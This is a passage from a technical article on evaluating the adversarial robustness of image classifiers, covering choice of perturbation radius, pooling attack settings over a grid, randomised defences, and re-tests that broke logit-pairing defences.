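That conclusion is too strong, because a curve can fall steadily to zero and still be too high at smaller radii. Parametric Noise Injection, which Popovic and colleagues used as a counterexample to the checklist from Athalye and colleagues, adds random noise inside the network. It passes both radius checks but remains vulnerable to an attack that averages the gradient over the noise. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports the same problem without any randomness. In four defences, one term of the attack's loss dominated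 the rest and steered the search in a poor direction, but the checks did not clearly reveal the problem.

### When curves cross

A single radius can also give a misleading comparison between two sound defences. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations with one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. At the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the first network had 70.3% accuracy and the second had 58.9%. The second was more accurate at larger radii, and the area under its curve of accuracy against radius was slightly greater.

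Such reversals were common in their tests. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at ten ℓ2 radii, 17 moved by at least five places. However, only five of the 20 had been trained on ℓ2 perturbations, so the rankings might be more stable among networks trained for that norm.

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, as a share of the area that the most robust network for each image would achieve. This avoids choosing a radius, but it gives weight to very large radii, where many perturbed images may no longer fit their labels. The area also averages over the range, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show which model is better at the radius that matters to a user, although the curve does.

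### Choosing the evaluation radius

Most evaluators use conventional radii. Besides the familiar 8/255 under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues list standard CIFAR-10 radii of 12 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute pixel changes, and 0.5 under ℓ2. The standard ImageNet radii are 40 under ℓ1, 3 under ℓ2 and 4/255 under ℓ∞. A radius is meaningful only for its norm and input space, so an attack on the vectors inside a language model needs its own.

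Repeating a comparison at a second radius is an easy way to check whether the conclusion depends on the conventional choice. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 throughout and then repeats the main comparison at 8/255. The networks trained at the larger radius were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images, but the overall trends held.

Researchers comparing attacks choose the radius for a different reason. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) set it separately for each model so that the best attack would leave roughly 50% accuracy, because good and poor attacks give almost the same figure near zero or near the model's ordinary accuracy. In practice, the best attack left between 31.2% and 69.5%. On an undefended ImageNet network, PGD left 51.0% and the paper's own attack left 37.0%. A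 much larger radius would have hidden this difference because both attacks would have succeeded on every image.

Brendel and colleagues used radii from 0.33 for an adversarially trained MNIST network down to 0.0006 for the undefended one. Accuracies measured at such different radii do not show which model is more robust, but the study was not meant to compare the models' robustness.

Huang and colleagues chose radii on similar grounds for 42 pretrained image networks, many of which lost much of their apparent robustness when the attack ran for longer. They settled on an ℓ∞ radius of 0.375/255 because it left a usable spread of results. A real attacker would not work within that limit, because rounding the pixels to whole numbers on the 0-to-255 scale would undo the perturbation. They also tried other radii. In the table, an image survives if the correct class still scores above the wrong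 class that scored highest before the attack. The last column is the median of the individual networks' losses in robustness, so it does not equal the difference between the two medians beside it.

| ℓ∞ radius | Median survival, 10 steps | Median survival, 100 steps | Median loss from extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 66.69% | 56.05% | 6.81 points |
| 0.375/255 | 48.71% | 33.89% | 9.75 points |
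| 0.5/255 | 33.35% | 17.80% | 10.66 points |
| 0.75/255 | 15.13% | 4.68% | 6.40 points |
| 1/255 | 6.15% | 1.32% | 3.75 points |

The extra steps made the most difference at radii in the middle of the range. An evaluator who tested only at 1/255 would have seen a typical loss of under four points and might have concluded that ten steps were nearly enough. A convergence test is therefore most informative at a radius where the model still classifies a fair number of images correctly under attack, even if the final claim concerns another radius.

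For a claim about a defence, the evaluator should take the radius from the threat model and fix it before seeing the results. If two defences' curves of accuracy against radius cross, an evaluator who picks the radius afterwards also decides which defence looks more robust.

### The training radius is a different number

Adversarial training also has a radius, which limits the perturbations used in training. The defender can set this hyperparameter to any value, but the threat model fixes the radius used for evaluation. The two are easy to confuse because they are often equal. *FrameShield* (2025), a defence for detecting unusual events in video, uses 0.5/255 for both because training at 1/255 or 2/255 was unstable and gave poor results even on unaltered video. That is a good reason to train at 0.5/255, but not a reason to assume that attackers would stay within that radius.

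The training radius has a large effect on the curve, and it explains why Durgule's two Fashion-MNIST networks were so far apart at a radius of 0.2. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, varied it more finely, training CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ radii up to 12/255 and attacking each with 20-step PGD at a range of radii. For one architecture, ResNet-18, they obtained these accuracies:

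| Attack radius | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.85% | 79.08% | 76.69% | 71.01% |
| 4/255 | 56.39% | 65.46% | 68.50% | 65.20% |
| 6/255 | 35.31% | 50.31% | 58.60% | 58.97% |
| 8/255 | 19.37% | 36.20% | 48.77% | 52.53% |
| 12/255 | 4.28% | 15.48% | 31.17% | 39.27% |

Each column is one network's curve, and it falls from top to bottom, as it should. Along a row, the best network is usually one trained at a larger radius than the attack's. Across all of Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, the best training radius was 2/255 against attacks at 1/255, 8/255 against attacks at 4/255, and 11/255 against attacks at 6/255. Training at a still larger radius gave worse results. Against an attack at 2/255, the network trained at 12/255 did eight points worse than the one trained at 4/255. Sridhar and colleagues recommend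 raising the training radius until the error under the chosen attack starts to climb on validation data. All these figures come from one kind of attack, so a stronger one could change the order where the gaps are small, as in the 6/255 row.

Some researchers regard a larger training radius as an unfair advantage. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its method with ReBAT, a rival form of adversarial training that can switch to a radius of 10/255 partway through. With the larger radius, ReBAT's final accuracy rose from 50.70% to 51.09% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but fell from 82.05% to 78.82% on unaltered images. The paper describes this option as not fully in line with the usual fairness setting. Holding the training radius equal makes sense when comparing training methods, but a larger one is legitimate when measuring how robust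 the finished networks are, as long as they are all evaluated at the same radius.

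## Taking the maximum over the grid

The threat model fixes the radius, and the evaluator may vary every other parameter of the attack. An attack setting is one combination of values for these parameters, which include step size, step count and number of restarts. A grid is the finite set of settings that an evaluation runs.

### The procedure

For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the evaluator works as follows:

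1. Fix the norm, the radius ε and the test examples before looking at any results.
2. List the attack settings.
3. Record the model's loss and label on each unaltered example.
4. Run every setting on every example, and discard any perturbed input that lies outside the allowed region.
5. For each example, keep the highest loss that any run reached. Separately, note whether any run produced a wrong label.
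6. Report the average of the highest losses, the share of examples that never got a wrong label, or both.

Step 3 includes the unaltered image among the candidates, so accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues similarly add the result of a one-step attack, which takes little compute. For each image, they pool it with the final points of ten PGD runs (five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10) and keep the most damaging of the eleven. Their pooled attack therefore can't do less damage than the one-step attack, unlike Rajhans and Khawarev's PGD, which did less damage than a single step.

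### Why another setting never hurts

Let $\ell_i(a)$ be the highest loss that setting a reaches on example i, and let $\ell_i^\star$ be the highest loss anywhere in that example's allowed region. For a grid G, the procedure keeps

$$M_i(G)=\max_{a\in G}\ell_i(a).$$

As for any attack, $\ell_i(a)\le\ell_i^\star$, and the largest of these losses obeys the same limit. Now add settings to G to get a larger grid G′. The maximum over G′ includes every value that the maximum over G included, so it can't be smaller. Together,

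$$M_i(G)\le M_i(G')\le \ell_i^\star.$$

Averaging over the examples preserves both inequalities. A larger grid can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never push it below the true robust accuracy on those examples, so a badly chosen setting only wastes computation.

The first inequality holds only if the evaluator keeps the old results and adds the new ones. If they rerun the whole evaluation with fresh random starts, the figure can rise or fall, even with a longer attack. The second inequality concerns the examples tested. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Neither inequality bounds the obscurity, the distance remaining between $M_i(G)$ and $\ell_i^\star$.

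### The worst setting and the worst case per example

There are two ways to boil a grid down to one accuracy figure, and they can be far apart. Suppose an evaluator runs three settings on ten inputs, all of which the model labels correctly when nobody has altered them:

| Setting | Inputs it breaks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 6, 7 | 80% |
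| Any of the three | 1 to 7 | 30% |

The worst single setting gives a robust accuracy of 60%. The per-example worst case, which counts an input as broken if any setting breaks it, gives 30%. Both are valid upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, but 30% is tighter, and it fits the threat model better because an attacker can use different settings on different inputs.

Write f(a(x)) = 1 if the model still labels x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The checklist in Carlini and colleagues asks for the left-hand side of

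$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a\in G} f(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a\in G}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)).$$

The inequality holds because, on each input, the minimum over all settings is at most the result of any single setting, so the same is true of their averages over inputs.

In the table, setting C breaks half as many inputs as A or B, but removing it would raise the per-example accuracy to 40%, the same as removing B. A setting lowers the per-example accuracy only by breaking inputs that the others miss, and the separate accuracies don't show which inputs those are. Three settings with separate accuracies of 60%, 60% and 80% could have a per-example accuracy of 60%, if A and B break the same four inputs and C breaks two of those, or of 0%, if no two settings break the same input. The evaluator therefore has to record the results for each input.

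Carlini and colleagues say that the worst attack is often very close to the per-example worst case on real networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* supports this with results from AutoAttack, which it introduced and which pools four attacks example by example. In the paper's main table of 46 deterministic networks, the best single attack came within half a point of the pooled robust accuracy on 39. The largest gap was 2.2 points, with 29.1% for the best single attack and 26.9% for the pool. Different settings of one attack probably overlap even more than these four attacks do.

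However, the best single attack varied between networks, and choosing the wrong one could greatly overstate robustness. One network kept 89.5% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD but fell to 0% under another of the four attacks. An evaluator has to run all four to know which is strongest, and can then calculate the per-example figure from the same results.

Researchers still fairly often report accuracy under the single strongest attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the DiffPure defence, ran two versions of AutoAttack and reported the lower of the two accuracies. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports the lowest accuracy from up to four attacks in a column headed "Best attack".

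Carlini and colleagues give a further reason to prefer the per-example figure. If papers test defence 1 against attack X and defence 2 against attack Y, or report each attack separately, readers get statements such as "1 is better against X, 2 is better against Y", which are of little use, especially if one of the attacks is weak. Pooling the attacks gives each defence one number under one threat model.

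### Highest loss and most errors

The setting with the highest average loss need not be the one that causes the most errors. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, and two settings reach the following losses on four examples:

| | Losses | Mean loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 12, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3.08 | 1 |
| Setting B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 4 |
| Highest per example | 12, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 4.13 | 4 |

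With two classes, the model misclassifies an example exactly when the cross-entropy loss is above 0.69. Losses of 12 and 1.5 are therefore both errors, although the model gives the correct class a probability of about six in a million in the first case and 22% in the second. A loss of 0.1 means a probability of 90%, so the prediction is correct. An evaluator who picked the setting with the higher mean loss would choose A and report 75% robust accuracy, even though B reduces it to 0%.

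Pooling by example removes the conflict here because, with two classes, a higher loss never turns a wrong prediction into a correct one. It can with more classes, as in the earlier ten-class example, so step 5 keeps two records.

Robust accuracy is the right measure for claims about how often an attacker succeeds and for comparing defences. Mean cross-entropy suits neither purpose well. It has no upper bound, so a single example can dominate it, as the loss of 12 does for setting A. It also depends on the scale of the network's outputs, which a defender can change without changing any predicted label.

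Mean loss is the better figure when the loss itself matters. This is the case for models that predict a quantity, where errors vary in size, and for checking how well adversarial training has minimised its objective, the adversarial risk. Loss is also useful for comparing two searches on one network, since it can rise on an image before the predicted label changes.

The rule for keeping the worst point should match the figure the evaluator reports. Huang and colleagues use the correct class's lead over one fixed rival class for both. They keep the point that reduces this lead the most, and they count an image as surviving if the lead is still positive.

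### Tuning the attack on the test inputs

Carmon and colleagues chose their PGD settings to "maximally reduce the accuracy of our model" and then reported the model's accuracy under those settings. Anyone trained in machine learning will find this suspicious, because choosing a model's settings on the test set is a well-known mistake. If someone tries fifty models and reports the best test score, that score is partly due to luck and overstates how well the model will do on new data.

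Choosing attack settings on the test inputs is legitimate because, in a white-box threat model, the attacker has the weights, the input and its correct label, and can try settings on that input until one works. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" attacker who will take as long as necessary. An evaluator who didn't tune on the test inputs would be measuring robustness to a more limited attacker than the threat model allows.

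The inequality $\ell_i(a)\le\ell_i^\star$ holds for every setting $a$, including one that the evaluator picked after looking at example $i$. The search may find an error by luck, but the model still makes that error. The average result of a tuned attack over repeated draws of the test set therefore can't exceed the adversarial risk. No such inequality holds for a defence tuned on the same measure.

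An evaluator with limited computing time can also tune the attack on a sample of the test images and run only the settings that work best on it on the rest. This is valid, but the bound on the remaining images may be looser, because other settings might work better on them.

Taking the maximum over the grid has two limits. First, if the threat model restricts how many times an attacker may query the model, the queries spent on tuning count towards the total. An attacker with 10,000 queries per image who tries 20 settings has an average of only 500 for each. Second, a claim about the attack is different from a claim about the model. Someone who claims that an attack works well with its default settings has to choose those defaults without looking at the models used to test the claim.

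### Randomised models

The proof assumed that the model has one loss at each point. Some defences add fresh random noise every time they classify an input, so the same image can be classified correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Taking the maximum over many noisy measurements then partly selects for noise that happened to make the model do worse.

Suppose a randomised model misclassifies an image on 10% of tries, independently each time and regardless of any perturbation. An evaluator attacks each image with 20 PGD settings and classifies each result once. If any error counts as a successful attack, the measured robust accuracy will be about 0.9^20, or 12%, even though an attacker who gets one try fails 90% of the time.

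More generally, let R(x′) be the model's average loss at x′ over its own randomness, and let $\hat R_a$ be a noisy but unbiased measurement of it at the point $x_a$ that setting a returns. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat R_a\big]\;\ge\;\max_a R(x_a),$$

and the excess tends to grow with the noise and with the number of settings. A larger grid can now push the estimate past the true worst case. The remedy is to choose the perturbation with one set of measurements and then score it with new ones. The new measurements played no part in the choice, so on average they give R at the chosen point, which can't exceed the maximum of R over the allowed region.

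Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, apply this remedy to purification defences, which use a generative model to clean each image, with fresh noise, before classifying it. They save the perturbed images during the attack and evaluate them again afterwards. They warn that an evaluator who counts a success at the first noisy error can overestimate the attack. One earlier attack, DiffAttack, looked much weaker after this check:

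| Defence | Published accuracy | Evaluated again, one cleaning | Evaluated again, 50 cleanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Discrete diffusion | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% |

Lucky noise explains only part of the difference. The accuracies on unaltered images differ too (the published figure for the discrete defence was 100%, against 85.68% with one cleaning), so the two evaluations probably used different images. The last column is also for a different classifier, which combines 50 cleaned copies of each image. Combining copies raised the continuous defence's accuracy on unaltered images from 89.00% to 93.33%, so the number of copies is part of the model and the evaluator should state it.

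Combining copies doesn't always help the defence. Against Du and colleagues' own attack, the continuous defence had 45.69% accuracy with one cleaning and 42.75% with 50. If a perturbation makes the model err on 60% of tries, a single try is still right 40% of the time, but a combination of many tries is nearly always wrong.

A single random misclassification inflates an attack's measured success if it is counted directly in the score, but it can also weaken the attack by ending the search too early. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), AutoAttack accepted a perturbed image as adversarial after one wrong label, so it could keep an image that usually gets the right label. The paper's corrected version evaluates candidates 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy, and measured robust accuracy fell by up to 10 points.

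AutoAttack's original evaluation of randomised defences averaged each attack's results over five runs of the model and, for each image, used the attack with the better average. This is much safer than counting an image as misclassified if any single run gets it wrong. But if the same five runs were used both to choose the attack and to score it, the choice still slightly favours attacks that did well by chance. On one defence, the two PGD versions left robust accuracies of 48.8% and 49.4%, and pooling them lowered the figure to 45.6%. That is a bigger gain from pooling than on any of the 46 deterministic networks, though some of it may be noise.

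Counting any error is correct under a different threat model, in which the attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider this attacker in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the model is right with probability p on each try, it is right on all N tries with probability p^N. The 12% in the example above is then the true robust accuracy for N = 20. An evaluator who reports this accuracy should state N, because the accuracy on any image with p below 1 approaches zero as N grows.

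Lucas and colleagues recommend also testing a deterministic version of the defence, which reuses the same random seed for every prediction, so that the proof for the grid applies again. In two of the three defences they tried, the deterministic version was about as robust as the original. For DiffPure, accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when the model alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, not the randomness. The experiment can't show whether the remaining 21 points come from the noise protecting the model or merely interfering with the attack. Du and colleagues' much lower figures for the same kind of defence suggest that interference accounts for a good part of the difference.

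Carlini and colleagues similarly advise fixing the randomness, confirming that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. They also note that an attack on a randomised model often has to repeat each step with several noise draws to get a reliable gradient. The number of draws becomes another parameter in the grid. The DiffPure evaluation used 20, chosen after a search for the smallest number beyond which accuracy stopped falling.

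### Spacing, and winners at the edge

It makes sense to space step sizes by a constant factor, such as two, and to express them as fractions of ε. The difference between ε/100 and ε/50 matters about as much as the difference between ε/2 and ε, whereas an evenly spaced list would crowd its values at the large end. The AutoAttack paper compared seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. Carmon and colleagues used three, each twice the last, with three step counts and five restarts. At a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, their network had these accuracies:

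| Steps | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

The middle step size, about a third of ε, was the best or joint best in every row, so the optimum probably lies within the range tested. If the largest or smallest value had been best, the optimum could have been outside the range, and the evaluator should have extended the grid and run it again. More steps or restarts can't weaken the attack once the results are pooled, so for these the evaluator looks for the point where robust accuracy stops falling. Going from 40 to 60 steps at the middle step size changed nothing, and Carmon and colleagues settled on 40. They later raised the number of restarts to 20, which lowered robust accuracy by another 0.2 points.

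In the last column, 40 steps did slightly worse than 20. The difference means little, because the runs were separate and had different random starts, and Carmon and colleagues saw variation of around 0.05 points between repeats of one attack. But it does show why the guarantee applies to pooled results and not to neighbouring cells of a table.

For an ℓ∞ attack, there is no use in trying step sizes above 2ε, because a step of 2ε already takes a pixel from anywhere in its allowed range to one end of it. In the AutoAttack paper's comparison on 43 networks, the best version of PGD was most often the one with steps of ε/4 and momentum (which carries over part of the previous move). Most of the networks where 2ε worked best had masked gradients. So if 2ε gives the strongest attack in the grid, that is a reason to suspect the gradients rather than to try larger steps.

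A narrow grid around a library's default can miss the best settings. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches over attacks and their parameters. The attacks it found typically had a step size of 0.1 and at least 60 steps, compared with defaults of 0.025 and 40. A grid that only halved and doubled the default step size would have gone no higher than 0.05.

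An evaluator also cannot reuse the winning settings on the next defence, because the best step size and the number of steps needed "substantially differ" between defences, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They also change with the radius. Carmon and colleagues retuned the step size at each of four other radii, trying 0.001 to 0.005 at a radius of 0.008 and 0.005 to 0.02 at a radius of 0.039.

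Many evaluators save time by searching in stages. Mosbach and colleagues first searched over step size and step count, then ran the chosen attack with many restarts. Results from Brendel and colleagues suggest that this usually works. Their full evaluation tried eight values of an attack's main parameter, with five repetitions of each. Using one value instead of eight reduced the performance of PGD and the other attacks by only about 4%, while using one value and one repetition reduced it by roughly 15% to 19%. Once an evaluator has a good value, repeating the attack seems to help more than trying further values. But Brendel and colleagues also saw large losses for PGD when the step size was too small, so evaluators still need to search for a good value.

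A staged search can pick the wrong setting when the best setting for one run is not the best for many. Suppose one setting always breaks half the images and never breaks the others, while another has a 40% chance of breaking each image on each run. After one run, the first has broken 50% of the images and the second about 40%. After ten runs, the first has still broken 50%, but the second has broken about 99%. Carrying two or three step sizes into the restart stage guards against this with modest extra compute.

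Every PGD setting follows the same gradient, however finely an evaluator divides the step sizes. Lucas and colleagues measured what this can miss on k-winners-take-all, a defence with masked gradients. They searched small slices of the allowed region, of one to six dimensions, by brute force, random sampling and PGD. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any of the methods found. On the defended network, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images found by any method, 20 runs found 91%, and brute force found 95%. The grid should therefore include at least one attack that is quite different from PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns that close relatives of PGD are unlikely to give very different results.

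### The same effort for every defence

The measured accuracy of a defence is its true robust accuracy plus a gap for the errors that the search missed. When an evaluator compares two defences, the difference in their measured accuracies is

$$\hat A_1-\hat A_2=(A_1-A_2)+(g_1-g_2),$$

where A is a true accuracy and g is a gap. If defence 1 faces a weaker search, $g_1$ is likely to be larger and defence 1 looks better than it is. Every defence should therefore face the same radius, the same images and the same grid, including any retuning.

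Carmon and colleagues' comparison shows how hard this is in practice. They tuned their attack against their own network and then used it on other people's, so any bias from tuning counted against their own method, which is the right direction for an error. But on a rival network pretrained on ImageNet, their tuned attack left accuracy at 57.7%, while a standard attack with half the steps and no extra restarts lowered it slightly further, to 57.4%. A footnote to their table reports 52.9% for the same rival on a tenth of the test set, under an attack with 1,000 restarts. They never ran more than 20 restarts against their own network, so its 62.5% should not be compared with the 52.9%.

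Applying the same attack effort to every defence is not enough if that effort is too small. Huang and colleagues ran the same attacks on every network they tested. Under a 10-step attack, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had got right before the attack. With 200 steps, that fell to 8.4%, whereas the figure for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2.0 points. The 10-step attack therefore overstated ViT-B/16's robustness far more than DINO ViT-S/16's. The common grid should be large enough for measured robustness to level off even on the defence that needs the most searching.

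*AttackBench* (2024) argues that papers test new attacks against their predecessors with different settings and different numbers of calls to the model, which can favour one attack unfairly. It gives all attacks the same maximum number of calls. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which uses the same framework, specifies that this maximum includes both forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps, because a step that averages 20 gradients needs 20 times as many passes as an ordinary one.

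### Cost

An attack with K steps and r restarts needs Kr gradients per image, and a grid needs the sum of Kr over its settings. Carmon and colleagues' nine settings require 1,800 gradients per image. Their final attack, with 40 steps and five restarts, requires 200 and ran on the CIFAR-10 test set in 30 minutes on four graphics processors. At that rate, the whole grid would take about four and a half hours, compared with 28 hours to train the network on the same number of processors. Larger grids soon take longer. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 200, the time to attack their 42 networks rose from 2.15 to 41.03 processor-hours.

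Evaluators can avoid some of this computation. With a constant step size, a 60-step run includes the 20-step and 40-step runs, so saving the results at steps 20 and 40 covers all three step counts. That would halve Carmon and colleagues' grid to 900 gradients per image. Evaluators can also drop each image as soon as an attack succeeds on it, as they can with restarts, but then they can't measure the accuracy under each setting or the highest loss. Someone who wants those as well can run the full grid on a sample of images and use the shortcut on the rest.

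### What to disclose

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report every hyperparameter of the attack and how they chose it, above all the number of iterations. For a grid, evaluators should list every setting, including the unsuccessful ones, so that readers can see whether the strongest setting was at the edge of the grid. They should also say whether the main result is for the worst single setting or the worst case for each example across all settings, whether each run kept its best point or its last, and how many images the result covers. For a randomised model, readers also need the number of noise draws per gradient, the number of evaluations used for each final label, and whether those evaluations were new.

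Carlini and colleagues prefer a short results table with a few different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one full of near-duplicates. The full grid can go in an appendix. The worst perturbed version of each image is the most useful thing to release with the results. Anyone with the model can then confirm the reported errors in one pass over the test set, and can add results from new settings without repeating the original search.

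## How much fuller grids have changed reported robustness

Replacing a single default PGD setting with a fuller search has lowered measured robust accuracy by between half a percentage point and more than 65 points. The drops were largest for logit pairing, a family of defences that two groups re-tested in 2018, and smallest for adversarially trained networks, although some of those also dropped substantially.

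### Logit pairing on MNIST

A network's logits are the scores it gives to the classes before converting them into probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the logits of two images. In adversarial logit pairing, the images are an original and its perturbed copy, so training still requires an attack. In clean logit pairing, they are two unaltered images picked at random, usually from different classes. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Clean pairing and squeezing need no attack during training, so they take far less computation than adversarial training.

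They also seemed to work. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing, compared with 93.2% for a form of adversarial training. Their attack used the common default of 40 steps of size 2.55 within a radius of 76.5, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

Mosbach and colleagues suspected that this default was too weak. Kannan and colleagues had not released their clean-pairing and squeezing networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own and tested them on 1,000 random test images. They drew heatmaps of accuracy for different step sizes and step counts, and found that larger steps and more of them made a stronger attack. They then repeated the stronger attack from up to 10,000 random starting points. The adversarially trained networks in this table saw only perturbed images during training:

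| MNIST network | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 1 run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Under the default attack, logit squeezing appeared to be a defence that needed little compute but gave up some robustness, whereas the strongest attack left it with almost none. The new squeezing network was not an exact copy of the original, since it scored about 16 points below the published 86.4% under the same attack. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurate the original network would have been under the strongest attack, but it is strong evidence against the training method.

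The winning step size was 50, which is about two thirds of the radius and nearly twenty times the default.

### What the settings did and what the restarts did

Changing the step size and step count lowered the reported robustness of logit squeezing by 31.6 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The corresponding drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points for clean logit pairing, and 2.5 and 4.7 points for the adversarially trained network.

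The better setting raised the number of gradients per image only from 40 to 200, whereas 10,000 restarts raised it to two million. But each change's share of the drop in robustness depends on the order of the tests. The tables contain no result for 10,000 restarts of the default attack, which might have broken some of the images that the larger steps broke.

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images along two random directions. For the clean-pairing and squeezing networks, the loss had many separate peaks. Larger steps and restarts helped so much because a larger step can carry the attack past a low peak and a restart can begin near a higher one.

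The loss histograms mentioned earlier also came from a model defended with clean logit pairing. On some images, PGD reached a high loss from only a small fraction of 10,000 starting points. If PGD breaks an image from one starting point in a thousand, 100 restarts have a 90% chance of failing to break it, but 10,000 restarts will almost certainly succeed.

The MNIST results also show that weak PGD settings can make a network look as if it masks gradients. SPSA, which needs no gradient, beat the default PGD attack on all seven defended networks that Mosbach and colleagues tested. The adversarially trained network kept 92.9% accuracy under SPSA and 95.2% under PGD. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box one as a symptom of masking, so an evaluator might have blamed the network rather than the PGD settings. With the larger steps, a single PGD run came within two points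 of SPSA, or beat it, on every network that used adversarial training or adversarial pairing. It beat SPSA by 15 points on clean pairing and squeezing. It therefore makes sense to tune PGD before drawing conclusions from such a comparison.

### CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at a radius of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. All the accuracies are low because this radius is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, they used targeted attacks, which try to make the network give a particular wrong label, here chosen at random.

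| Network | 10 steps of 2, 1 run | 400 steps of 4, 1 run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial-pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
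| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training and pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the PGD settings accounts for 20.0 of the 25.3 percentage points of measured accuracy that logit squeezing lost, and for 8.4 of the 9.3 points that the adversarially trained network lost. That network's measured accuracy fell by more than half, so a default attack can be unreliable even against an adversarially trained network.

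The short attack's limited reach probably explains part of this fall. Its ten steps of 2 can move a pixel by at most 20, while the pixel's allowed range is up to 32 wide. Mosbach and colleagues had also trained the network against this short attack, so the default evaluation only repeated the attack used in training.

The released Tiny ImageNet network gives the cleanest comparison, because Kannan and colleagues trained it themselves and its weights were the same in every test. It beat the adversarially trained network by 6.3 points under the default attack but trailed it by 12.7 points under the strongest, so an evaluator who used only the default would have recommended the worse defence.

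Adversarial logit pairing may still add a little to adversarial training. When networks were trained on half original and half perturbed images, it raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When they were trained only on perturbed images, the gain was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise on 1,000 images. Kannan and colleagues had reported a gain of 24 points on the full ImageNet.

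### The ImageNet claim

Kannan and colleagues had already used a grid for that ImageNet result. Their 27.9% was the lowest accuracy from eight kinds of attack, and they had varied the step size and step count of the multi-step attacks. But they tried no step size above 2/255 and no more than 10 steps, at a radius of 16/255. The multi-step attacks were therefore all short, and those that began at a random point could not always cross the allowed range. The grid lacked a strong attack, and taking the worst result over several weak ones does not make up for that.

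Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a released ImageNet network. They first raised the number of steps in the network's own evaluation code from the default 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged. Under targeted attack, the network gave the correct label for 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen label for 98.6%. Under an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, it gave the correct label for 0.1%.

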